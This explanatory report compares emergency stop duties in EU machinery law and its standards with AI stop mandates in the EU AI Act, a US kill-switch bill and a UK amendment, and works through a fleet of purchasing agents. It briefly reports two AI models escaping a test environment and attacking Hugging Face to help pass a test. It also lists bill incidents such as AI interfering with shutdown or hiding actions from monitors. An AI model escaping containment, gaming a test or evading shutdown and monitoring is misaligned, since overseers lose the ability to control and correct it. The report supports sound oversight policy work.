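# Emergency stop rules in machinery law as a model for AI stop mandates

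## What an emergency stop is in machinery law, and which AI rules resemble it

An emergency stop is a function that a person triggers with a single action, usually pushing a red button, to halt a hazardous process and so avert or reduce danger. European law has required most machines to have one since the first Machinery Directive of 1989. The legal duty fills less than a page, and technical standards specify the buttons, circuits and restart procedures.

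Legislators have recently begun to write similar duties for artificial intelligence. An AI stop mandate is a legal duty to be able to halt, suspend or shut down an AI system, or a legal power to order such a halt. The European Union has enacted one, and members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament have proposed others. Anyone who drafts or judges these rules has to decide what must stop, who may stop it and how it may restart. Machine builders have long had to answer the same questions. Only some of their answers apply to software, because a program has no moving parts to bring to rest and may run in many places at once.

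### How a machine is built, and the ways it can stop

A robot might feed a press that forms car doors from sheet steel. The robot lifts a sheet from a stack, lays it between the two halves of the die (the shaped tool that forms the metal) and draws back its arm. The press closes and opens, and the robot takes out the finished panel. A fence surrounds both machines, and an operator works at a control panel outside it.

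Actuators are the parts that turn energy into movement, here the hydraulic cylinder that drives the press and the electric motors in the robot's joints. The control system receives signals from buttons and sensors and switches the actuators on and off in the right order. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the closing die, which could crush a hand, or the swinging arm.

The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers stopping in section 1.2.4 of Annex III, which contains the mandatory safety requirements for design and construction. The section distinguishes between normal, operational and emergency stops.

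A normal stop is the routine way to shut a machine down. Every machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete halt, and every workstation must have one that stops some or all of the machine, depending on the hazards there. Stop controls take priority over start controls. Once the machine or its hazardous functions have stopped, the energy supply to the actuators concerned must be shut off. The press operator would use the normal stop at the end of a shift. The press would finish its stroke and the robot would park its arm, and then the drives would lose power.

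An operational stop leaves the energy on. A manufacturer may provide one where production requires it, for instance so that the robot can hold its arm still between batches and then resume without delay. Because a fault could make a powered motor move again, the machine must monitor the standstill and maintain it.

The emergency stop is for danger, and section 1.2.4.3 sets out what it must do:

- The machine has one or more emergency stop devices, with which people can avert danger that is present or about to arise.
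- Portable machines that the user holds or guides by hand are exempt. So are machines on which the device would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the risk calls for.
- People can recognise the control, see it clearly and reach it quickly.
- The device stops the hazardous process as fast as possible without creating new risks.
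- Where necessary, it starts or permits protective movements. A press might open again to free a trapped hand.
- The stop command holds after the person lets go, until someone deliberately releases the device. The device cannot lock into its pressed position without also giving the stop command.
- Releasing the device permits a restart but does not cause one.
- The function works at all times and in every operating mode.
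- The emergency stop is a backup to other safeguards and does not replace them.

This clause requires the hazardous process to stop. It does not require the power to go off, and on some machines a power cut would itself be dangerous. If the robot held its steel sheet with an electromagnet, a power cut would drop the sheet, and section 1.2.1 of the same annex does not allow a piece that the machine is holding to fall. The aim is a safe state, in which the stopped system no longer endangers anyone, whether or not its power is off. Standards sort stops into categories 0, 1 and 2, according to when, if ever, the actuators lose power.

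Under the backup rule, a factory could not replace the fence with more emergency stop buttons. The fence normally keeps people away from the die, and the emergency stop is for when somebody has got past the fence or something else has gone wrong.

Under neighbouring provisions, the operating mode a worker selects overrides everything except the emergency stop. Where a machine has several control positions, using one normally locks out the others, but stop controls and emergency stops keep working at all of them. For machines designed to work together, section 1.2.4.4 requires stop controls that can also halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. For example, the stop button on a press must also stop the robot working with it if the robot's arm could injure someone reaching into the die.

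### The machinery laws since 1989

Directive 89/392/EEC introduced the duty in 1989. Directive 98/37/EC consolidated that directive and its amendments in 1998, and Directive 2006/42/EC later replaced it. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation will bind manufacturers directly, rather than through the national laws that a directive requires member states to pass.

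The emergency stop clause has changed little. The 1998 text already contained the exemptions, the requirement to stop the machine quickly without creating new dangers, and the rule that releasing the device must permit a restart but not cause one. In 2006 the legislators added the operational stop as a separate function. They also required the emergency stop to be available in every operating mode and to serve as a backup to other safeguards. The 2023 clause repeats the 2006 clause almost word for word, but it changes "must" to "shall" and adds "related products", such as interchangeable equipment, alongside machinery.

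The provisions around the clause have changed more. Under the Regulation, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to bring about a hazardous situation. The Regulation also sets requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an undefined phrase that suggests machine learning. A stop clause that dates from when machines used relays and hydraulic valves will therefore apply to machines that run learned software.

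The Regulation will not govern software that drives no machine. Its main definition of machinery is an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, fitted with a drive system. It also excludes information technology equipment that falls under the EU's directives on electrical and radio equipment. A server in a data centre is not a machine in this sense, so any duty to be able to stop the AI model running on it has to come from other legislation.

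### Three AI stop mandates

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the AI rule most like the machinery clause. The Act puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Others belong to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. People must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use. Under point 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system come "to a halt in a safe state".

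The AI Act's stop provision clearly resembles machinery law but gives designers much less detail. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Point 4(e) does not require that people can reach the stop quickly, that the command stays in effect after they release the control, or that the function works in every mode, and the Act does not define "safe state". The Act also does not settle who must implement the oversight measures. The provider (the party that places the system on the market) may build them into the system where technically feasible, and may also specify measures for the deployer (the party that uses the system) to put in place.

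None of this is binding yet. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The 2026 reform also moved the AI rules for machinery out of the AI Act and into machinery law.

Congressmen Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas have proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, two advanced models had escaped from a supposedly secure test environment that week and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models, in search of material that would help them pass the test.

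The bill covers only companies that operate a covered AI system, offer it to others through an interface or hosted service, and took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would update both definitions every year.

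Within 90 days of enactment the Secretary would have to issue a rule obliging these companies to maintain the technical capability for four actions:

- stopping inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce output;
- ending users' access to the system;
- suspending access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
- shutting the system down.

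The bill also describes a graduated set of measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might limit the model's speed, its users' access or its share of computing power. It might disable a single capability, suspend the system or shut it down, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must *consider* requiring this framework, and must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The final rule must therefore include the four capabilities but could omit the gentler steps.

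Under a separate part of the bill, the company can be ordered to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, if the Secretary determines, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Tests in controlled conditions do not count.

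After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its telemetry, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. Civil penalties can reach $2 million a day for violations in general and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

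Machinery law is meant to avert impending danger, while an order under H.R. 9917 can be issued only after an incident. Concealment from a monitor counts as an incident even if nobody has been harmed, which narrows the difference. Whether a shutdown removes the danger is a harder problem. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies and supports the bill in principle, told Computer Weekly that shutting down an agent does not remove any foothold it has already gained in someone else's network. Marlin would ask whether the system can still cause harm, "regardless of whether it's on or off", which a machine builder would recognise as the question of the safe state.

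The British proposal covers data centres as well as AI models. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled it as new clause NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel told the House of Commons on 2 June 2026 that there is "no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

The clause, UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow regulations under which the Secretary of State could direct the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that it runs. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a compromise of important network and information systems, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" covers large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential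 services, significant damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

NC12 covers the practicalities of stopping in more detail than H.R. 9917. Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment, provide secure channels for receiving the direction and hold regular exercises. They could resume operations only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. Failure to meet these requirements would be an offence. The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a direction. If the government itself closed premises or turned systems off, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

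NC12 did not come to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes on three other amendments before the bill passed the Commons on 16 June. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then took up the idea in a House of Lords amendment, which ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* describes. The government rejected it in September. According to the BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if the same systems remained available elsewhere. This is a fair argument against trying to keep foreign models out, but it is weaker where the attack runs on computers in a British data centre, which was part of Sobel's case.

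Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. It concerns finding out how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. As of 5 December 2026, the bill is still passing between the two houses. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

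| Rule | Who can start the stop | What stops | When | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, section 1.2.4.3 | Anyone who can reach the device | The hazardous process | Danger is present or impending | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The people in charge of oversight | The high-risk AI system | Not specified | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
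| H.R. 9917 | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security by order | Inference, access or the whole system | For an order, after a covered incident | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 |
| UK clause NC12 | The Secretary of State | A data centre or AI systems in it | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a catastrophic risk | No vote in the Commons; government opposed to the idea |

Only Article 14(4)(e) describes something like a machinery emergency stop, a function within reach of the person watching the system. Under H.R. 9917 and NC12, a minister or cabinet secretary issues the order or direction from a distance, and other people have to carry it out.

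### A fleet of software agents

Distance and delay matter more for software than they might seem to. A hypothetical wholesale company leaves its purchasing to 400 software agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out. Two cloud regions, which are separate groups of data centres, run 200 agents each. Every agent places one order every 10 seconds, so the fleet places 40 orders a second. Then a fault in the price data makes them all buy goods that nobody needs.

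If the stop command takes 30 seconds to reach the whole fleet, another 1,200 orders go out in the meantime. If it reaches only one region, the other keeps placing 20 orders a second. The danger at the press is usually over once the die and the arm stop moving, but even a complete halt of the fleet can still cost its owner money, because suppliers' staff will pack and ship the earlier orders unless someone cancels them.

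The three AI mandates would barely apply to this case. Purchasing is not among the uses listed in Annex III, so Article 14 would not apply. H.R. 9917 would not bind the wholesaler, because it sells no AI. It might bind the company that supplies the model, and if the agents depend on that company's servers, suspending the wholesaler's account would stop the agents in both regions at once. NC12 would require a catastrophic risk, and unwanted stock is not one. Even in a more serious case, a direction to the British data centres would leave 200 agents running if one of the two regions were outside the United Kingdom.

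## How standards turned a short legal duty into specific designs

The emergency stop clause requires a control that people can see and reach quickly, but it does not specify a red button on a yellow background. That design comes from technical standards. European product law has left such details to standards since 1985, when a policy called the New Approach limited legislation to "essential requirements".

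### From a legal requirement to a listed standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request to give detail to a legal requirement. The European Commission described most of the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The law states a result, such as a stop control that people can reach quickly.
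2. The Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised bodies: CENELEC for electrical engineering, ETSI for telecommunications and CEN for most other fields.
3. Experts appointed by national standards bodies draft the text. Commission officials may attend and advise, but they do not draft or vote.
4. The draft goes out to public enquiry. National bodies vote and send comments, and anyone with an interest in a member country may comment too, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. A second, formal vote normally follows.
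5. The Commission compares the finished standard with the law and with its own request. If satisfied, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only a listed standard creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a listed standard falls short of the law, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the listing.

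Makers do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that depart from it lose the presumption of conformity. They must then show directly that the machine meets the legal requirement, using a risk assessment, calculations or test results. Proving this is usually more work than buying a standard button, which helps explain why emergency stops look so alike.

### From EN 418 to ISO 13850

The first European standard on emergency stops was EN 418, CEN's *Safety of machinery* (1992). It set out design principles that applied whatever the machine's energy source, and it served as a harmonised standard under both the first Machinery Directive (1989) and its 1998 successor.

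The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then based a worldwide standard, ISO 13850, on EN 418. The requirements in the first edition, *Safety of machinery* (1996), take up about three pages. A second edition replaced EN 418 in Europe in November 2006, and a third appeared in 2015.

ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop on machines in general. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover the electrical details, IEC 60947-5-5 for the button and IEC 60204-1 for the machine's electrical equipment, including the wiring. Standards for particular kinds of machine take precedence where they differ from the general ones.

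An engineer fitting an emergency stop to the car-door press would therefore take the required functions from ISO 13850, buy a button that conforms to IEC 60947-5-5 and connect it according to IEC 60204-1. A standard for presses might change some details.

Unlike the 1996 text, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) defines a "span of control", the section of machinery that a particular stop device halts, and has clauses on portable and cableless control stations. It also adds a requirement that designers make the emergency stop function safe enough that nobody has to think through the consequences before pressing the button.

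That last rule would be hard to carry over to H.R. 9917, which requires the Secretary to consider side effects on critical infrastructure. A press designer settles such questions before the machine is sold, so the operator does not have to do so in an emergency.

### The clause behind each feature

The table gives clause numbers from the 1996 edition. Later editions renumbered some of them.

| Feature | Clause | Failure it prevents |
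|---|---|---|
| Mushroom-shaped button, or a rope, bar or handle | 4.4.1 | Someone in a hurry fumbles with a small control |
| Device at every operator's station and wherever else people need one | 4.4.2 | The person who sees the danger has to run to the control or reach past the hazard |
| Direct opening contacts | 4.4.3 | The circuit stays closed although someone has pressed the button |
| Latching | 4.4.4 | The stop command ends when the hand comes off the button |
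| Red control, on yellow where practicable | 4.4.6 | People lose time looking for the control |
| Automatic stop if a pull-rope breaks or comes loose | 4.5.2 | A snapped rope leaves part of the machine without a working stop |

ISO requires direct opening contacts, the one feature that is not visible from outside. In a conventional stop circuit, current flows while the machine is allowed to run, and pressing the button separates two contacts to interrupt it. If a spring did the separating, the machine could keep running after the button was pressed, because the spring could break or be too weak to part contacts that had welded together. With direct opening, the movement of the button forces the contacts apart through parts that do not depend on springs.

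The legal clause itself requires the latch and bans a button that locks in without sending the stop command. Such a button would be dangerous because a worker who saw it pressed in would assume the machine was safe to approach. The 1996 standard added that if the latch or another part of the device fails, sending the stop command takes priority over holding the button in.

ISO 13850 is much less specific about the position of emergency stop buttons than about their colour. A red button on a yellow background suits both a press and a conveyor, but the right number of buttons depends on the size of the machine, where its danger zones are and how many people work at it. The standard requires a button at each operator's station and leaves the designer to decide where else they are needed.

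### How a general phrase ruled out a real product

Some products on the market did not fit neatly within either the law or the standards. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2014) covers several of them. The Machinery Working Group, where the Commission discusses the directive with national authorities and other interested parties, approved the paper in November 2014.

The flap stop is a device found on small machines such as bench drills and normally made outside the EU. A yellow flap with a red mushroom-shaped button covers the machine's ordinary start and stop buttons. When someone hits the red button, the flap swings in and presses the stop button underneath.

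The flap stop has the right colours and shape, but if the flap is left open, for example after someone lifts it to start the drill, hitting the red button may not stop anything. The 2006 directive requires the emergency stop to be available at all times. The group concluded that a flap stop could not guarantee this and so could not serve as the emergency stop. The requirement applies to flap stops even though the directive does not mention them.

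The case was less clear for protective collars, the raised rings around a button that keep people from knocking it by accident and keep debris from jamming it. They are useful on construction machinery but can get in the way of a hand. The group allowed collars that leave the button accessible and have no sharp edges. It rejected full collars "in principle" but let makers show by testing that a particular one was suitable.

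A maker who departs from the usual design must prove that the new design achieves the result the law demands, which in this example is quick access to the button. Evidence that the collar was strong or that it reduced accidental stops would not be enough.

At that time no standard specified which collars were acceptable. The group noted that a proposed amendment to ISO 13850 included a test of whether a collar impairs access. The 2015 edition defines "protective shroud" and has a clause on preventing unintended operation.

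The paper also covered the supply disconnector, the switch that cuts a machine off from its electricity supply. IEC 60204-1 allows it to serve as an emergency stop if the operator can reach it easily and it is one of several types that can safely interrupt a running motor. Arcing may damage a switch built only to isolate an idle circuit if someone opens it under load. A disconnector used this way must be red, and any background must be yellow. The European Commission paper describes this use as an exception and an ordinary emergency stop device as preferable wherever possible.

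Pressure-sensitive mats, light curtains and laser scanners also stop machines when they detect a person who comes too close. The group classed them as protective devices. The emergency stop is only a backup to such devices, so a machine that has them still needs an emergency stop.

These rulings took a long time. The paper's picture of a flap stop comes from a Danish document of 2005, nine years before the group approved the final text.

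### The draft standard on human oversight of AI

The same procedure is under way for the AI Act. The Commission first requested standards for it in 2023, and JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting them. The draft that details Article 14, including its "stop" button, is prEN 18229-3.

Human oversight originally shared a draft with logging and transparency. Comments on that draft closed in November 2024, according to the Serbian standards body (ISS 2025). In March 2026, Part 3 still covered both oversight and transparency (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The version the German standards body published on 7 August 2026 covers only oversight and is 29 pages long, according to its contents list (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

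The clause on intervention functions has four specific headings: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The first three match Article 14's wording on rejecting a system's output, and only the last is about stopping the system. The section on safe state transition starts on page 23, as do two of the others, and the next clause starts on page 24, so it gets a page at most. In 1996, ISO 13850 gave about three pages to the emergency stop. The Act does not define "safe state", so the standard has a lot to specify in that space.

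Other headings cover topics that machine builders address elsewhere or not at all. The draft starts with risk scenarios, then covers the "reaction timeframe". It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. A separate heading covers cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time.

The time available to intervene is a sensible basis for choosing between these measures. If a recruitment system wrongly rejects an applicant, a reviewer may have days to reverse the decision. An AI system that balances load on an electricity network might cause a blackout within a second or two. A person could need ten seconds to read an alert and respond, so even a well-designed stop button would not help.

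A machine that is exempt from the emergency stop must still have its guards and other protection. An AI system may have no equivalent of a guard, so the effect of the subclause on infeasible intervention is important. The subclause strengthens the Act if it obliges the provider to install an automatic cut-off where people are too slow to intervene. But if it only excuses the provider from real-time oversight, the systems that act fastest could end up with the least protection.

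The Commission's Joint Research Centre paper *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* accepts that it may be impossible to lay down oversight measures for every AI system. It calls for clear requirements on how providers choose, implement and test them. That is reasonable given the range of high-risk systems, but it makes the standard less like ISO 13850. An inspector can see that a button is green or that a flap is open, but to judge a choice of oversight measure, the inspector has to read the provider's risk assessment and decide whether the reasoning is sound.

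A rule about how to select a measure may also partly conflict with the European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards. Under the checklist, reviewers look for reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements that concern the product's design and properties rather than the competence or resources of the company behind it. A selection rule can meet these criteria only if it leads to something testable in the product.

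One way to judge the finished standard is by how easily an authority could use it to reject a faulty stop button. Suppose a recruitment system has a stop button on a web page, and the button disappears whenever the operator's login expires. A machinery inspector could reject an equivalent device because the function must be available at all times. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act has no such wording. An authority could still argue that the oversight was not effective, but this would be much easier if the standard required the stop to be available whenever the system was running.

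The German enquiry on the draft human oversight standard closed on 7 October 2026, and CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced a result by 5 December. The first standard listed under the AI Act was EN 18286 on quality management. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Its enquiry had closed on 22 January, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, so the remaining steps took about nine months. At the same pace, the human oversight standard would be listed in July 2027, five months before the first high-risk requirements apply.

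Providers who want to start earlier can use interim advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

### Delay, industry influence and paid access

The main argument for standards is that they force somebody to make the design decisions that legislators leave open. The emergency stop standard turned the legal phrase "quickly accessible" into a button at every operator's station, so a worker who changes factories still knows what to look for. Standards are also easier to revise than laws. The emergency stop clause in the law has barely changed since the 1990s, while the standard has gained rules for cableless controls.

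Critics point first to delay. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records that Part 1 of the AI oversight series, on logging, was due to go to enquiry in February 2025 but went in May 2026. The Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards" at a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025, according to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

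The timetable is not unusual when measured from the law itself. A human oversight standard in mid-2027 would come three years after the AI Act, and EN 418 appeared three years after the 1989 directive. The pace of revision is more worrying. About ten years passed between the first and second editions of ISO 13850, and nine between the second and third. Buttons changed little in that time, but AI systems change substantially within a year, so a standard written around today's systems could be out of date soon after its listing.

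To catch up on delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) set up a small drafting group and decided to skip the formal vote on any delayed standard that passes its enquiry. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. Someone who correctly identified a gap in the rules on safe states could therefore fail to change the first edition, which providers would rely on when the Act begins to apply. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

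In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, filed a formal complaint with the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The European Commission replied that technical work needs industry's expertise and that companies are the main users of the results. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

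That figure is hard to verify because the committee's membership list does not give professional affiliations and the Commission has no official statistics to check the answers against. "Independent" experts may include consultants with corporate clients, and the complainant wanted them to name those clients. A head count is also a poor measure of who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting. The EU funds some counterweight to industry. Each year it gives, on average, €1.37 million to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC, for standards work in all fields.

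The Commission's review is a further check, and there is evidence that it has some effect. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the AI drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail. The Commission also refused to accept the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management requirement, because "risk" means something different in the standard than in the Act. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and described the review as meaningful, but she suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

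Critics have had the most success objecting to paid access. Standards bodies hold copyright in their texts and sell them, so people may have to pay to read rules with legal effects. Two non-profit organisations took the Commission to court after it refused to release some harmonised standards. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure (Euronews, 2024).

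The ruling is less useful to people who want to influence a standard. The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal lists it, and that the duty to disclose therefore does not cover drafts or minutes. In a letter of April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman was more cautious, writing that the Court took no position on papers from the drafting stage.

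During the German enquiry, DIN sold the draft on human oversight at prices starting at €105.20. BSI, the British standards body, let people read the draft and comment on it on a web page titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, which showed four comments in August 2026.

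## Deciding what an emergency stop can be relied on to do

An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger, reaches the control and operates it in time. Machinery law therefore treats it as a backup. The designer must first reduce the risk by other means, in an order set by law.

### The order of risk reduction

Section 1.1.2(b) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation gives manufacturers three steps:

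1. Eliminate the hazard through the design of the machine or, if that is impossible, make the risk as small as possible.
2. Take protective measures against the risks that remain.
3. Inform users of any risk still left, and of the training and protective equipment they need.

ISO 12100, the general standard on designing safe machines, calls this the three-step method and explains the order. A safe design feature is part of the machine and is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people can get round them, and people may not follow instructions. Only the first step can remove a hazard. After each step the designer checks whether the risk is low enough and whether the measure has created a new hazard.

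At the car-door press, the robot is part of the first step because it loads the sheets automatically, which keeps people's hands away from the die. The designer can also put the setting and maintenance points outside the danger zone. But the die still has to open wide enough to take a sheet and release a finished panel, so the crushing hazard remains.

The fence comes at the second step, with an interlocked gate. Opening the gate stops the press and the robot, and neither can start again until somebody closes it. If a person could reach the die from the gate before the press stops, the gate also needs a lock that holds it shut until the danger is over. At the third step, the manual might warn maintenance staff about pressure left in the hydraulic system.

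ISO 12100 puts the emergency stop in the second step too, but separately from guards and protective devices. It is one of the "complementary protective measures", along with ways to free trapped people and to isolate the machine from its power supply. Under the 2015 edition of ISO 13850, it must not replace safeguards or other safety functions (those whose failure could raise the risk). The 1996 edition already described the emergency stop as a backup for use when something else fails.

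In its guide to the 2006 directive, the European Commission says that the emergency stop "does not itself provide protection". An interlock on a gate acts whenever the gate opens, even if no one is watching, but an emergency stop does nothing until someone activates it. It can then keep a dangerous situation from becoming an accident, or at least make the injury less severe.

ISO 12100 dates from 2010 and is under revision. A draft that ISO circulated in December 2024 keeps the three steps and extends the standard to the safety implications of machine learning. A second draft failed its vote a year later, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*. Another ISO draft, dated July 2026, was open for comment in Germany until 14 September.

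### Machines that need no emergency stop

The Regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop "would not lessen the risk". The European Commission interprets this as a comparison with the normal stop. A large centrifuge, for example, might take several minutes to run down. An emergency stop that was no faster than the normal one would not reduce the risk, and one that braked harder might break the machine apart.

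The manufacturer of such a machine can leave out the emergency stop, but the normal stop must then be easy to identify, see and reach, even for people who do not know the machine. The exemption removes a second control, but people can still stop the machine.

An emergency stop that is no faster than the normal stop may still be necessary if it allows another measure the risk calls for, such as opening a press to free a hand. Portable machines are also exempt. Someone using a hand drill already has a finger on the switch, so a separate button would rarely be quicker.

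A machine is not exempt from needing an emergency stop just because people react too slowly to prevent some of the injuries it can cause. If the die of a press closes in a third of a second, nobody can hit a button in time to save a hand already under it. The press still needs an emergency stop, because the button can halt it sooner than the normal stop would and other dangers develop more slowly. Machinery law also requires a guard to protect against the fast danger.

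A provider might argue that its AI system acts too quickly for a human stop to be "appropriate" under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. By the reasoning of machinery law, that speed is a reason to add an automatic safeguard but does not justify leaving out the stop.

### How far a person gets before the machine stops

Suppose that the gate interlock has failed and a worker is walking towards the die at 1.6 metres per second. A colleague at the control panel has a hand beside the emergency stop and needs 1 second to react. The press then needs 0.4 seconds to come to rest. Both times are illustrative. Before the press stops, the worker covers

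1.6 × (1 + 0.4) = 2.24 metres.

If the colleague has to walk 3 metres to the button at the same speed, that adds almost 1.9 seconds, and the worker covers 5.24 metres. This is why the law requires controls that people can reach quickly.

A light curtain stops the press when something interrupts its beams. This removes the second a person would take to react and press the emergency stop, so a worker moving at 1.6 metres per second travels only 0.64 metres past the curtain in the 0.4 seconds the press takes to stop. The designer can place the curtain further than that from the die.

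ISO 13855 is the standard for this calculation. The current edition is the third, which ISO published in November 2024. The safety equipment maker Pilz gives the new formula in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

- S is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the hazard, in millimetres.
- K is the speed of approach, which is 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for the arms and hands.
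- T is the time in seconds from the moment the sensor responds until the risk is under control. It includes the response of the safety controls, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance.
- D<sub>DS</sub> is how far part of the body can get through or past the safeguard before it responds.
- Z is an extra distance for factors such as measurement error and brakes that weaken with use.

At a hand speed of 2,000 mm per second and a response time of 0.4 seconds, the distance is 2,000 × 0.4 = 800 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the designer may use the walking speed instead, which gives 640 mm. If a hand could get 80 mm through the curtain before the curtain responded, and another 20 mm were needed for measurement error, the curtain would have to stand at least 740 mm from the die. A designer who measures the response time, T, must use the slowest of ten measurements.

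The formula has no term for human reaction time, because the safeguards it applies to do not depend on anyone noticing a danger. ISO 13855 covers light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats, interlocked guards and two-hand controls, among other safeguards, but does not list emergency stops. Two-hand controls involve a person but do not rely on that person spotting a danger, because the operator must hold down two buttons to keep the machine moving, and taking a hand away to reach for the die stops it.

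The standard's speeds do not cover people who run, jump or fall. A worker who trips towards the die could reach it before a correctly placed light curtain has stopped the press, so even a good safeguard leaves some risk.

### The same calculation for a fleet of agents

The wholesaler's purchasing agents place 40 orders a second. If a person needs 60 seconds to notice the faulty orders and give the stop command, 2,400 orders go out in that time, and another 1,200 go out while the command spreads.

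An automatic monitor could replace the person, for example by tripping when spending in any one second exceeds a limit. The table uses an assumed trip time of 1 second.

| What triggers the stop | Time to trigger | Time to take effect | Orders sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 3,600 |
| A monitor that sends a command to every agent | 1 second | 30 seconds | 1,240 |
| A monitor that blocks orders at a single exit point | 1 second | Almost none | About 40 |

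Automatic detection cuts the total by about two thirds. Most of the remaining orders go out because the stop command is slow to spread, and blocking them where they leave the company's systems avoids that delay. Detecting faulty orders is also harder than detecting an object with a light curtain, because the monitor has to distinguish them from a legitimate busy period. A spending limit would miss an agent that bought the wrong goods at the usual rate.

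The press designer can gain time by moving the light curtain further from the die, and the wholesaler could gain time by holding every order for five minutes before sending it to the supplier. The 3,600 faulty orders would then still be in the queue when the fleet stopped, and staff could delete them. The delay would slow purchasing, which may be acceptable for office supplies but not for goods whose price changes by the second.

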